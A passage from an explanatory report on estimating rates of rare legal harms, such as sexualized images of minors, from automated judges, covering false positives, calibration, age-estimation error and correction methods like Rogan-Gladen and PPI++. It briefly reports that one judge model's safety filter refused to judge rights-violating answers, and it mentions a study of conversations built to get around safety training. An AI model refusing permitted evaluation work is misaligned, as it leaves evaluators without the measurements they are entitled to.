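| DeepSeek-V3 or Amazon mid-range* | 72.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 19.0% | 16.9% |
| LLaVA-7B, image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 47.4% |
| LLaVA-7B with caption and word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.3% | 46.8% | 85.2% |

*The published results print "min-range" for both combined detectors, but these lower figures fit the mid-range rule.

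The detectors that catch the most children give the worst estimates of a rare harm, though they can still be good for other purposes. Creţu and colleagues wanted to remove children from the training data of image generators, so they chose the methods with the highest sensitivity and accepted the loss of many harmless images. They also tested some detectors that flag far fewer images. On a second set of 2,000 images, MiVOLO, which estimates age from the face and body, wrongly flagged only 1.3 percent of images without children and caught 59.1 percent of those with children. With those error rates, a true rate of 0.5 percent would still be measured as 1.6 percent.

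Police tools have a similar bias by design. In *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025) explain that systems for finding child abuse images typically run at a sensitivity of about 99 percent, because a miss leaves abuse undetected, while a false alarm only takes an officer time to look at a picture. At that setting, their improved model's score implies that about 56 percent of its flags were correct on a test set in which at least 16 percent of the images came from a database of children's faces. The share of correct flags would be far lower on a stream of images where minors are rare.

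Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, 1.7 percent, in the "Challenge 25" test of age estimation from face photographs. This rate measures the opposite error from the 5.1 percent figure. NIST counts a false positive when the software puts a younger person at or above the age limit, which for a judge looking for minors is a miss. The rate also depends on a limit of 25, well above the legal line. In a sample of Grok's images examined by the research group AI Forensics, the median apparent age of the women was 22.5. A judge that flagged everyone who looked under 25 would flag more than half of those women even if it never misjudged an age.

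### Why specificity matters most for legal categories

Outputs that fit a legal category are usually rare because they have to meet every element of its definition. A system may produce many sexual images and many images of young people, but few that are both. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images. About 65 percent were sexualized, but The New York Times reports that the group identified only 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5 percent. Further conditions, such as sexually explicit conduct or lack of consent, can only reduce the share.

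When the harm is that rare, nearly every output lacks it and could be falsely flagged. At a true rate of 0.5 percent, adding one percentage point to the false positive rate raises the apparent rate by almost a full point, while adding one point to the sensitivity raises it by only 0.005 points. Even if Amazon's estimator identified every child, its apparent rate would rise only from 5.4 to 5.6 percent. For half of its flags to be correct at its present sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5.1 percent to about 0.3 percent.

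Showing that a judge is that specific takes a lot of labeling. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, at 95 percent confidence (the "rule of three"). An evaluator would therefore need about 1,000 non-cases with no false flags to show that the false positive rate is below 0.3 percent. The human labels would also need to be very accurate. Kireev and colleagues could not agree on 0.6 percent of their images, which is more than the harm rate in this example.

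MagicSchool, a school software company, ran into the same problem with judges that look for failures in its AI products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 such judges, each assigned one type of failure, such as mishandling a student's safety or making a false factual claim. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million verdicts, or 5.6 percent. A second model did not corroborate 94 percent of those reports.

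The second model could also be wrong, so a smaller test with human checks is more informative. On 2,482 synthetic cases, the 21 judges raised 4,002 flags in about 52,000 verdicts, a rate of about 7.7 percent. A review that combined fixed rules with human assessment confirmed 24 of those flags. Nearly all of the apparent failure rate therefore came from false positives.

The team then rewrote many of the instructions to cover only clear or pervasive failures. They also changed some of the models and, for some flags, required several runs of the same judge to agree. The flags fell to 88, and people confirmed 43 of them. The team had tuned the judges on the same cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. A company can decide that borderline failures no longer count, but an evaluator measuring a legal offense can narrow the instructions only as far as the statute allows.

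Rohlfs and colleagues also report that when a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day. They found that only the measurement had changed.

### When a judge misses more than it wrongly flags

Other judges err mainly in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect human rights, four models judged answers that people had also labeled. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged in every setup, so they would have understated the violation rate on that test set. ChatGPT made more false flags than misses. With one of the prompts, Fanar missed about fourteen violations for each false flag, partly because its safety filter often refused to judge the answers that violated human rights. An evaluator of illegal content should expect such refusals and has to decide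 how to count them. Counting them as "not flagged" lowers the apparent rate where the content is worst.

The extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chat agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. It compared the verdicts of an automatic pass/fail check with a human review of the full transcripts. In one batch, the human review found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In another batch, the check passed all 100 conversations, while the human review confirmed 23 defects. Some of the problems were serious, such as mishandling an order from a customer who had just mentioned a dairy allergy.

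In the formula, the apparent rate can be zero because there is no harm to find. It is also zero, whatever the true rate, if sensitivity and the false positive rate are both zero. Correcting the figure doesn't help in that case, because a correction can only rescale existing flags.

The gate flagged nothing partly because it never used the language model's scores or notes. The model scored each conversation on the agent's understanding of intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote such notes on 125. Of these, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the model filed 113 of them under brand voice because none of its three categories fitted. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

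So the same system could have produced an apparent defect rate of 0 percent from the gate or 57 percent from the notes, and probably neither was close to the truth. When two people independently labeled 80 of the test conversations, one found defects in 15 (19 percent) and the other in 9 (11 percent). If that sample is typical, the notes overstated the defect rate several times over, although Zhang and colleagues think both people missed some defects. Their results come from one product, and the test program deliberately generated many of the long, complicated conversations that the gate handled worst. The batch with 23 missed defects also relied on a single analyst.

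A result of zero flags is informative once the judge's sensitivity is known. The apparent rate is at least the sensitivity times the true rate, so the true rate can be no higher than the apparent rate divided by the sensitivity. If a judge flags none of 100 conversations, the apparent rate is probably below 3 percent, by the rule of three. If the judge is known to catch 80 percent of cases, the true rate is then below about 4 percent. The gate caught two of the nine recurring problems, or 22 percent, which raises the limit to about 14 percent. But nine problems is a small sample, and the 95 percent interval for that sensitivity runs from 6 to 55 percent. At 6 percent sensitivity, nearly half of the conversations could be defective without the gate flagging any of them.

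## How do a judge's scores and cut-off relate to a legal threshold?

Many judges produce a score, such as 0.73, and the evaluator chooses how high it must be to count as a flag. The judge's sensitivity and false positive rate hold only at that cut-off. Readers misunderstand what the numbers measure if they take a cut-off of 0.5 as the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", a cut-off of 0.95 as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or an estimated age of 17 as a finding that somebody is a minor.

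### Calibrated scores

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency. For every score s, the share of true cases among the outputs with that score must equal s:

P(true case | score = s) = s

For a judge's scores to be calibrated, 70 percent of the outputs scored 0.7 must be true cases, for example. Few outputs get exactly the same score, so evaluators group them into bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of true cases. The reliability table below shows this comparison for a hypothetical judge that scored 1,000 outputs, 70 of them true cases.

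| Score band | Outputs | Average score | True cases | Share of true cases | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The judge ranks outputs sensibly, since higher bands contain a larger share of true cases, but its scores are too high in every band. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its band:

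ECE = Σ (outputs in band / all outputs) × |share of true cases − average score| = 0.074

The scores are therefore off by 7.4 percentage points on average. This figure depends on how the evaluator draws the bands, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a wide band. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a judge can tell harmful outputs from the rest. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall rate has an ECE of zero. A judge that gave all 1,000 outputs a score of 0.07 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help an evaluator find the harmful ones.

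Studies of language-model judges mostly measure the judge's confidence that its own label is right, which is slightly different from a harm score. This confidence can be calibrated even when the harm scores are badly off. In the first example, the judge labeled 930 of 1,000 outputs correctly, so if it had stated 93 percent confidence in every label, its confidence would have been perfectly calibrated. Treating those answers as harm scores gives 0.93 for each of the 100 flagged outputs, of which 40 percent are true cases, and 0.07 for each of the other 900, of which about 1 percent are. These scores average 15.6 percent, about three times the true rate of 5 percent.

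### Are language-model judges calibrated?

LLM judges are overconfident in most published tests. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other subtly wrong. Each model had to pick the correct answer and state its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had an ECE of 39 points. The paper also measured confidence in two other ways: asking each question ten times and counting the votes, and reading off the probability that the model assigned to its answer. For GPT-4o, both methods did worse than asking the model to state its confidence, with ECEs of 47 and 45 points.

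How well calibrated a judge appears depends heavily on the test set. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that the stated confidence of a small fine-tuned judge had an ECE of 26 points on JudgeBench but only 0.7 points on RewardBench, an easier set. A judge that always claims to be nearly certain looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. They also trained a simple model to predict from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict was correct. Using that model's estimates halved the ECE on JudgeBench but raised it to 19 points on RewardBench, where the estimates were too cautious.

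*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested harm judging directly on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful. The six open general-purpose models tested were all overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 12.6 to 36.8 points. The worst calibrated, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. Its calibration error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, a difference that the overall ECE does not show. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest ECE but missed 54 percent of the harmful items. Four models built for moderation were better calibrated, with an average ECE of about 13 points.

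Those general-purpose models are small and several generations old, but larger ones have also been confidently wrong. *ObjexMT* (2025) had models identify the aim of conversations designed to get around safety training. Of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 got 14.9 percent wrong and Qwen3-235B got 47.7 percent wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared specialized safety classifiers and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate, but their confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75 points.

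Evidence on newer models comes mainly from other tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than the guesser. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a recent model's scores are calibrated, and has to check them on the harm in question.

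Overconfidence is often easy to reduce on a fixed test set. Temperature scaling converts each score to log-odds and divides by a single number, the temperature, which researchers fit to labeled examples. Hu's fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes about 0.62. Each score stays on the same side of 0.5, so the correction changes neither the flags at that cut-off nor the apparent rate.

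### Moving the cut-off

The next table applies four cut-offs to the hypothetical judge's 1,000 scores.

| Cut-off | Flags | False flags | Missed cases | Apparent rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 200 | 150 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 78 | 28 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 38 | 38 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 12 | 52 | 3% |

A higher cut-off produces fewer false flags and more misses. Depending on the cut-off, the published harm rate could be anything from 3 to 20 percent for the same system and outputs. At a cut-off of 0.6, the apparent rate matches the true rate of 7 percent, but only because 38 false flags offset 38 misses. Reported rates also depend on the decision rule when the detector is real. On the 10,000 web images that Kireev and colleagues labeled, switching Amazon's age estimator from the min-range to the mid-range rule would lower the reported share of images with children from about 15 to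 12 percent.

People who run moderation systems choose cut-offs according to the cost of each kind of mistake. If the scores are calibrated, the cheapest policy is to flag an output when

score > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off should be 0.1. Unitary's *How to select thresholds*, a moderation company's guide for customers, likewise recommends choosing a cut-off for each category according to "risk appetite", though it acknowledges that the company's scores are uncalibrated. Setting the cut-off this way is sensible for deciding what to block or review, but the number of flags then changes with the platform's priorities even if the number of illegal images stays the same. An evaluator who reports a count should therefore fix the cut-off in advance and show how the rate changes at other cut-offs.

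A cut-off can also go stale. OpenAI warns users of its moderation models that policies based on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. Its general model also checks for sexual content involving minors only in text. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in that category, whatever it shows, so an evaluator who relied on that score would find no such images at any cut-off. (Approved organizations can use a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material.)

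### Averaging scores instead of counting flags

An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by averaging the scores. If the scores are calibrated on the outputs being measured, their average equals the true rate, because among outputs with any score s, a fraction s are true cases. For uncalibrated scores, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between the average score and the true rate. The hypothetical judge's average score is 14.4 percent and the true rate is 7 percent. This gap of 7.4 percentage points equals the ECE because the judge's scores are too high in every band.

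If the evaluator recalibrates the judge by replacing each score with the share of true cases in its band, the average score becomes exactly 7 percent. Counting flags at a cut-off of 0.5 gives only 3 percent, because only the top band, with a new score of 0.60, exceeds the cut-off. The count misses 52 true cases in the lower bands and includes 12 false flags in the top band, so it is 40 cases too low. Even perfectly calibrated scores can therefore give the wrong rate when the evaluator turns them into flags.

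Averaging uncalibrated scores can give a far worse estimate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its probabilities added up to about 54 successes, but it solved nine. It solved three of the eight problems it scored from 0.80 to 0.89 and two of the 42 it scored from 0.50 to 0.59, so the scores still had some use for ranking. The model was forecasting its own success rather than judging harm, but an evaluator who averaged similarly inflated harm scores would overstate the rate of harm just as badly.

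### When the true rate changes

Calibration depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are harmful. On that set, an output that scores 0.8 has 4 to 1 odds of being harmful. Since harmful and harmless outputs are equally common, the judge must give this score to harmful outputs four times as often as to harmless ones.

The evaluator then uses the judge on a system where only 1 percent of outputs are harmful. Before scoring, the odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies them by four:

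4 × (1 / 99) = 4 / 99, which is a probability of 4 / 103, or about 3.9 percent

An output scored 0.8 now has about a 4 percent chance of being harmful. A judge with only two possible scores, 0.8 and 0.2, illustrates the effect on a harm rate. It gives the higher score to 80 percent of harmful outputs and 20 percent of harmless ones, so it is calibrated on the balanced test set. On the new system, where 1 percent of outputs are harmful, 20.6 percent get the higher score and the average score is about 0.32. Counting the outputs with the higher score therefore overstates the harm rate about twentyfold, and averaging the scores overstates it about 32-fold.

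To adjust every score for the new true rate, the evaluator would need to know that rate, which is what the evaluation is supposed to find. The same problem affects corrections fitted to balanced test sets such as Hu's. Those corrections suit a stream of content in which half the items are harmful.

The Bayes calculation also assumes that the judge scores harmful outputs the same way in both settings, and harmless ones too. New kinds of content can break that assumption. Afrin and Shihab moved judges between eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarizing, and checked whether a recalibration fitted on one task worked on another. One common method made calibration worse in 34 percent of cases, while temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled examples from the new task did so in 9 percent. Their judges scored answers for correctness, not harm, but the result suggests that even a small set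 of labels from the system under test is useful.

### Why a score is not a standard of proof

A calibrated score describes a class of similar items, whereas a standard of proof applies to a finding about one image or one defendant, based on all the evidence in the case. If 100 images each have a score of 0.95 for showing a minor, about 95 of them do, but the score doesn't identify which ones. If a birth certificate shows that the person in one of the images was 24, a court could not find that the person was a minor, even though the image's score is still 0.95.

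The class also depends on the judge and the test set. One calibrated judge can score an image 0.95 and another can score it 0.6, because they group it with different images. As the Bayes calculation shows, the probability attached to a score can fall from 80 to 4 percent when the mix of outputs changes, even though the image is the same.

Some lawyers read standards of proof as probabilities, especially the civil standard, which they treat as a probability above 50 percent. Even on that view, the probability is based on all the admissible evidence, while the judge's score is usually based only on the output.

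An estimated rate, however, can be sound even when no single case can be proved. If 1,000 images each have a calibrated score of 0.05, about 50 of them show minors. That is a good estimate of the total, but the scores provide very little evidence about any particular image.

### Estimated age and the eighteenth birthday

A person crosses a legal age threshold on a single day, but age estimates can be off by several years in either direction. In the August 2025 update of NIST's ongoing *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), 33 algorithms estimated the ages of people aged 18 to 24 from photographs taken at US immigration offices. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between estimated and actual age, ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Image quality also affects the error. Yoti's newest algorithm was off by an average of 2.4 years on police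 mugshots and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border.

A mean absolute error of 2.4 years, close to the best results on the immigration photographs, corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 years if estimates are normally distributed around the actual age. Suppose an evaluator runs an estimator with this accuracy on 1,000 images of people aged 20 and 20 images of people aged 16, and flags everyone whose estimated age is under 18.

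A 20-year-old gets a flag if the estimate is more than two years too low, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation. The probability of this is about 25.2 percent, which gives about 252 false flags. A 16-year-old gets a flag unless the estimate is at least two years too high. The probability of a flag is therefore about 74.8 percent, which gives about 15 correct flags among the 20. The total is about 267 flags, so the apparent rate is 26 percent, while the true rate is 2 percent. The table shows the results for other cut-offs.

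| Cut-off (estimated age) | 20-year-olds flagged, of 1,000 | 16-year-olds flagged, of 20 | Apparent rate | Correct flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 14 | 23 | 5 | 2.7% | 18% |
| Under 16 | 91 | 10 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Under 18 | 252 | 15 | 26% | 5.6% |
| Under 21 | 631 | 19 | 64% | 2.9% |
| Under 25 | 952 | 20 | 95% | 2.1% |

Setting the cut-off at the legal age of 18 gives an apparent rate 13 times the true one, even though the estimator is unbiased. There are 50 times as many people just above 18 as below it, so the estimator places far more adults below 18 than minors above it. A person whose estimated age is exactly 17 has only about a 3 percent chance of being 16. If the two ages were equally common, the chance would be about 61 percent.

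All of these figures concern photographs of real people whose ages NIST knew. For wholly synthetic figures, where the legal test is apparent age, an evaluator would have to measure the estimator's error again, against people's impressions. (Accuracy also varies by sex and region of birth.)

### Why a safety margin inflates a count

Businesses that sell alcohol or run adult websites use age estimates differently. Under a policy called Challenge 25, they accept anyone who appears to be 25 or older and ask everyone else for proof of age. The seven years above 18 are a safety margin. If the age estimates have a standard deviation of 3 years, a limit of about 24 (17 + 2.33 × 3) would let through only 1 percent of 17-year-olds.

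Real errors don't exactly follow the normal distribution, which predicts that about 0.4 percent of 17-year-olds would appear to be 25 or older. The lowest figure in the August 2025 update was 1.9 percent, for an algorithm from the company Idemia. A wider margin reduces these errors. For one algorithm from the company ROC, raising the limit from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds let through from 6.8 to 1.3 percent. The technology has improved quickly. The Challenge 25 rates in NIST's first results ran from 4.7 to 35.3 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7 percent.

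The margin is worthwhile for access control because a 20-year-old who appears to be under 25 has to show identification, which corrects the mistake. A published count has no such second check. Idemia's algorithm put about 90 percent of 20-year-olds below 25, so on the 1,020 images it would produce roughly 918 flags, about 20 of them correct. A more accurate estimator would make the count worse, and a perfect one would flag all 1,020 images because everyone pictured is under 25.

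An evaluator counting minors therefore needs to know how often the estimator gives adults an age below 18. NIST (2026) plots a related rate for each algorithm, the share of 25-year-olds who appear younger than each possible limit. But 25-year-olds are easier to classify than adults closer to 18. In the normal model, about 1 percent of 25-year-olds appear to be under 18, compared with 25 percent of 20-year-olds.

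## How can a reported rate be corrected, and how wide is its confidence interval?

The standard correction, applied earlier to a platform's posts, works backward from the apparent rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for disease screening, where a test misses some infected people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the formula that links the two rates:

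a = (1 − Sp) + J × t

Subtracting the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, from both sides and dividing by J gives the corrected rate, c:

c = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The subtraction removes the floor of false flags, and the division scales up what remains to allow for missed cases.

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 outputs, an apparent rate of 2.0 percent. In an audit sample, people have also labeled 500 non-cases and 100 true cases. The judge wrongly flagged 5 of the non-cases, so its specificity is 0.99, and it caught 90 of the true cases, so its sensitivity is 0.90. The corrected rate is

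c = (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.89 ≈ 0.0112

or about 1.1 percent, a little over half the apparent rate.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The ordinary 95 percent interval for the apparent rate runs from about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, so it doesn't contain the corrected rate. Correcting both ends of that interval with the same formula gives 0.8 to 1.4 percent, but this assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly, when they are estimates from a few hundred labels. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticized surveys of COVID-19 infection for making the same assumption.

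A proper interval has to include three sources of uncertainty: the outputs under test, the audited non-cases and the audited cases. With n outputs, m₀ audited non-cases and m₁ audited cases, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

Var(c) = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − c)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + c² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Each fraction is the sampling variance of a share. The weights (1 − c)² and c² reflect how strongly each error rate affects the corrected rate. In the example, a one-percentage-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while the same error in sensitivity moves it by about 0.01 points.

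| Source | Contribution inside the brackets (millionths) | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 outputs under test | 1.96 | 9% |
| 500 audited non-cases | 19.36 | 90% |
| 100 audited cases | 0.11 | 1% |

Dividing the total by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.52 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 1.1 ± 1.0 percent, or about 0.1 to 2.1 percent. It is almost four times as wide as the ordinary interval, and nearly all of that width comes from the five false flags in the audit sample.

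The standard error of a corrected rate can be larger than the rate itself. Edwards and colleagues applied the method to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests came back positive. The correction lowered the rate from 5.3 percent to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80 percent of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

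### An interval that works in small samples

The simple interval assumes that all three estimated shares are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when one of them rests on five errors. In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel proposed an adjusted version, which Lee and colleagues recommend for language-model judges. It adds a few imaginary observations to each sample, half of them flags and half not, so that a short run of luck can't make an error rate look precisely known. With z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

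a′ = (n × a + z²/2) / (n + z²)

Sp′ = (m₀ × Sp + 1) / (m₀ + 2)

Se′ = (m₁ × Se + 1) / (m₁ + 2)

The evaluator calculates the corrected rate c′ and the variance from these values, using the enlarged sample sizes n + z², m₀ + 2 and m₁ + 2. The center of the interval also moves by a small amount, d:

d = 2z² × [ c′ × Se′(1 − Se′)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − c′) × Sp′(1 − Sp′)/(m₀ + 2) ]

interval = c′ + d ± z × √Var(c′)

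In the example, the adjusted specificity is 496/502, or 98.8 percent, and the adjusted sensitivity is 91/102, or 89.2 percent. These give a c′ of 0.94 percent, a d of −0.01 percentage points and a margin of 1.12 percentage points. The interval runs from −0.2 to 2.0 percent, but a rate can't be negative, so the evaluator reports 0 to 2.0 percent.

The simple interval barely excluded zero, while the adjusted one includes it. The adjusted result is easier to defend because, with five false flags among 500 non-cases, the false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 percent, in which case all 200 flags could be false.

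Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several kinds of interval on about a million simulated data sets. The older intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's, contained the true rate far less often than the intended 95 percent. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval both contained it about 95 percent of the time. The Bayesian method starts with probability distributions for the true rate and both error rates, then updates them with the data. Its intervals were slightly shorter than the Lang–Reiczigel intervals, and it never produces a negative rate.

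Lee and colleagues ran a similar check for a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, using 1,000 outputs and 200 audit labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each true rate, their interval contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the crossover point.

### How to spend the labeling budget

The shares of variance indicate where more data would help. The next table shows how the simple interval in the example changes when only one sample size changes at a time.

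| Change | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| None | ±1.02 |
| 100,000 outputs instead of 10,000 | ±0.98 |
| 500 audited cases instead of 100 | ±1.02 |
| 2,500 audited non-cases instead of 500 | ±0.54 |

Running the judge on ten times as many outputs is easy but barely reduces the margin of error, whereas labeling 2,000 more non-cases nearly halves it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare violations of platform policies and bases its validation budgets on the number of non-cases required.

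Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels when the judge is fairly accurate:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/a − 1) × √[ (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) ]

In the example, the ratio of non-case to case labels is 49 × √0.1, or about 15.5, so 600 labels should cover roughly 564 non-cases and 36 cases. That gives a margin of ±0.97 points, compared with ±1.02 for the 500/100 split used above and ±1.29 for an even split. Because the rule depends on the error rates that the audit is meant to measure, Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot of, for example, ten labels of each type.

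When harm is rare, almost every randomly chosen output will be a non-case, though labeling is still needed to confirm it. True cases are harder to find. At a true rate of 1.1 percent, an evaluator would have to label about 8,900 random outputs to find 100 of them. True cases collected only from the judge's flags can't be used to measure its sensitivity, which would appear to be 100 percent because the judge flagged every one of them.

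### Is the judge worth using at all?

People could instead label 600 random outputs and ignore the judge. If the true rate is 1.1 percent, they would find about seven true cases, and the margin would be ±0.84 percentage points. That is narrower than the ±1.02 points from using 600 labels to correct the judge, even though the judge labeled 10,000 outputs.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better, assuming unlimited judge labels and a large, random audit sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent, and the true rate must not be too close to 0 or 100 percent. By their formula, a judge that is 95 percent accurate on both measures helps only when the true rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, the lower limit is still about 1 percent, and many legally defined harms are rarer than that.

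They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. At no true rate was any of them accurate enough to improve on an estimate from human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test. These results are for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and other methods make better use of the same labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

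Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's count is off on a random audit sample and subtracts that error from the judge's overall rate:

PPI estimate = apparent rate − (judge's rate in the audit sample − human rate in the audit sample)

To continue the example, suppose people label 600 further random outputs from the same system, with these results:

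| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True cases | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Non-cases | 8 | 584 | 592 |
| Total | 15 | 585 | 600 |

The judge's rate in this sample is 2.5 percent and the human rate is 1.33 percent, so the judge overcounts by 1.17 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the apparent rate of 2.0 percent gives an estimate of 0.83 percent.

The arithmetic can also start from the human labels. The audit sample happened to contain more flags than the other 10,000 outputs, 2.5 percent instead of 2.0, so it probably contained more true cases as well. PPI therefore lowers the human rate by the full difference of half a point. This is too much, because only about half of the judge's flags are correct. PPI++, a later version, multiplies the adjustment by a tuning factor, λ:

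PPI++ estimate = human rate in the audit sample + λ × (apparent rate − judge's rate in the audit sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is, and that a well-chosen λ makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. The best value depends on how much more likely a flagged output is to be a true case than an unflagged one:

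λ = n / (n + m) × [ P(true case | flagged) − P(true case | not flagged) ]

where m is the size of the audit sample. In the table, 7 of 15 flagged outputs are true cases and 1 of 585 unflagged ones, a difference of 0.465. Multiplying by 10,000/10,600 gives a λ of about 0.44. The PPI++ estimate is 1.33 + 0.44 × (2.0 − 2.5), or 1.11 percent.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, approach the problem from the theory of efficient influence functions. An influence function describes how much each observation moves an estimate, and the efficient one belongs to the estimator with the smallest possible large-sample variance. For yes-or-no labels, this estimator is simple to compute:

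1. In the audit sample, find the share of true cases among flagged outputs (7/15) and among unflagged ones (1/585).
2. Apply these shares to all 10,600 outputs. The 215 flagged outputs contribute about 100.3 expected cases and the 10,385 unflagged ones about 17.8.
3. Divide the total, about 118.1, by 10,600, which gives 1.11 percent.

The general version adds the average remaining error in the audit sample, which is zero here. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the method is equivalent in large samples to PPI++ with the best λ. The method has an advantage over PPI++ when the judge gives ratings or scores, because it can learn a separate conversion for each rating, while PPI++ applies one factor to all of them.

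The table below compares the methods on this audit sample. The margins come from the large-sample variance formulas, with the judge's true sensitivity assumed to be 0.90, its true specificity 0.99, and the true rate 1.12 percent.

| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels only | 1.33% | ±0.84 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.75% | ±0.98 |
| PPI | 0.83% | ±0.88 |
| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 1.11% | ±0.64 |

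Ordinary PPI does slightly worse than using the human labels alone, while PPI++ does clearly better. Matching PPI++ without the judge would take about 1,040 human labels, so the judge saves about 440, a worthwhile but modest benefit from 10,000 automatic labels. All four margins are approximate because only about seven true cases are expected in such an audit.

### Comparing the methods in simulations

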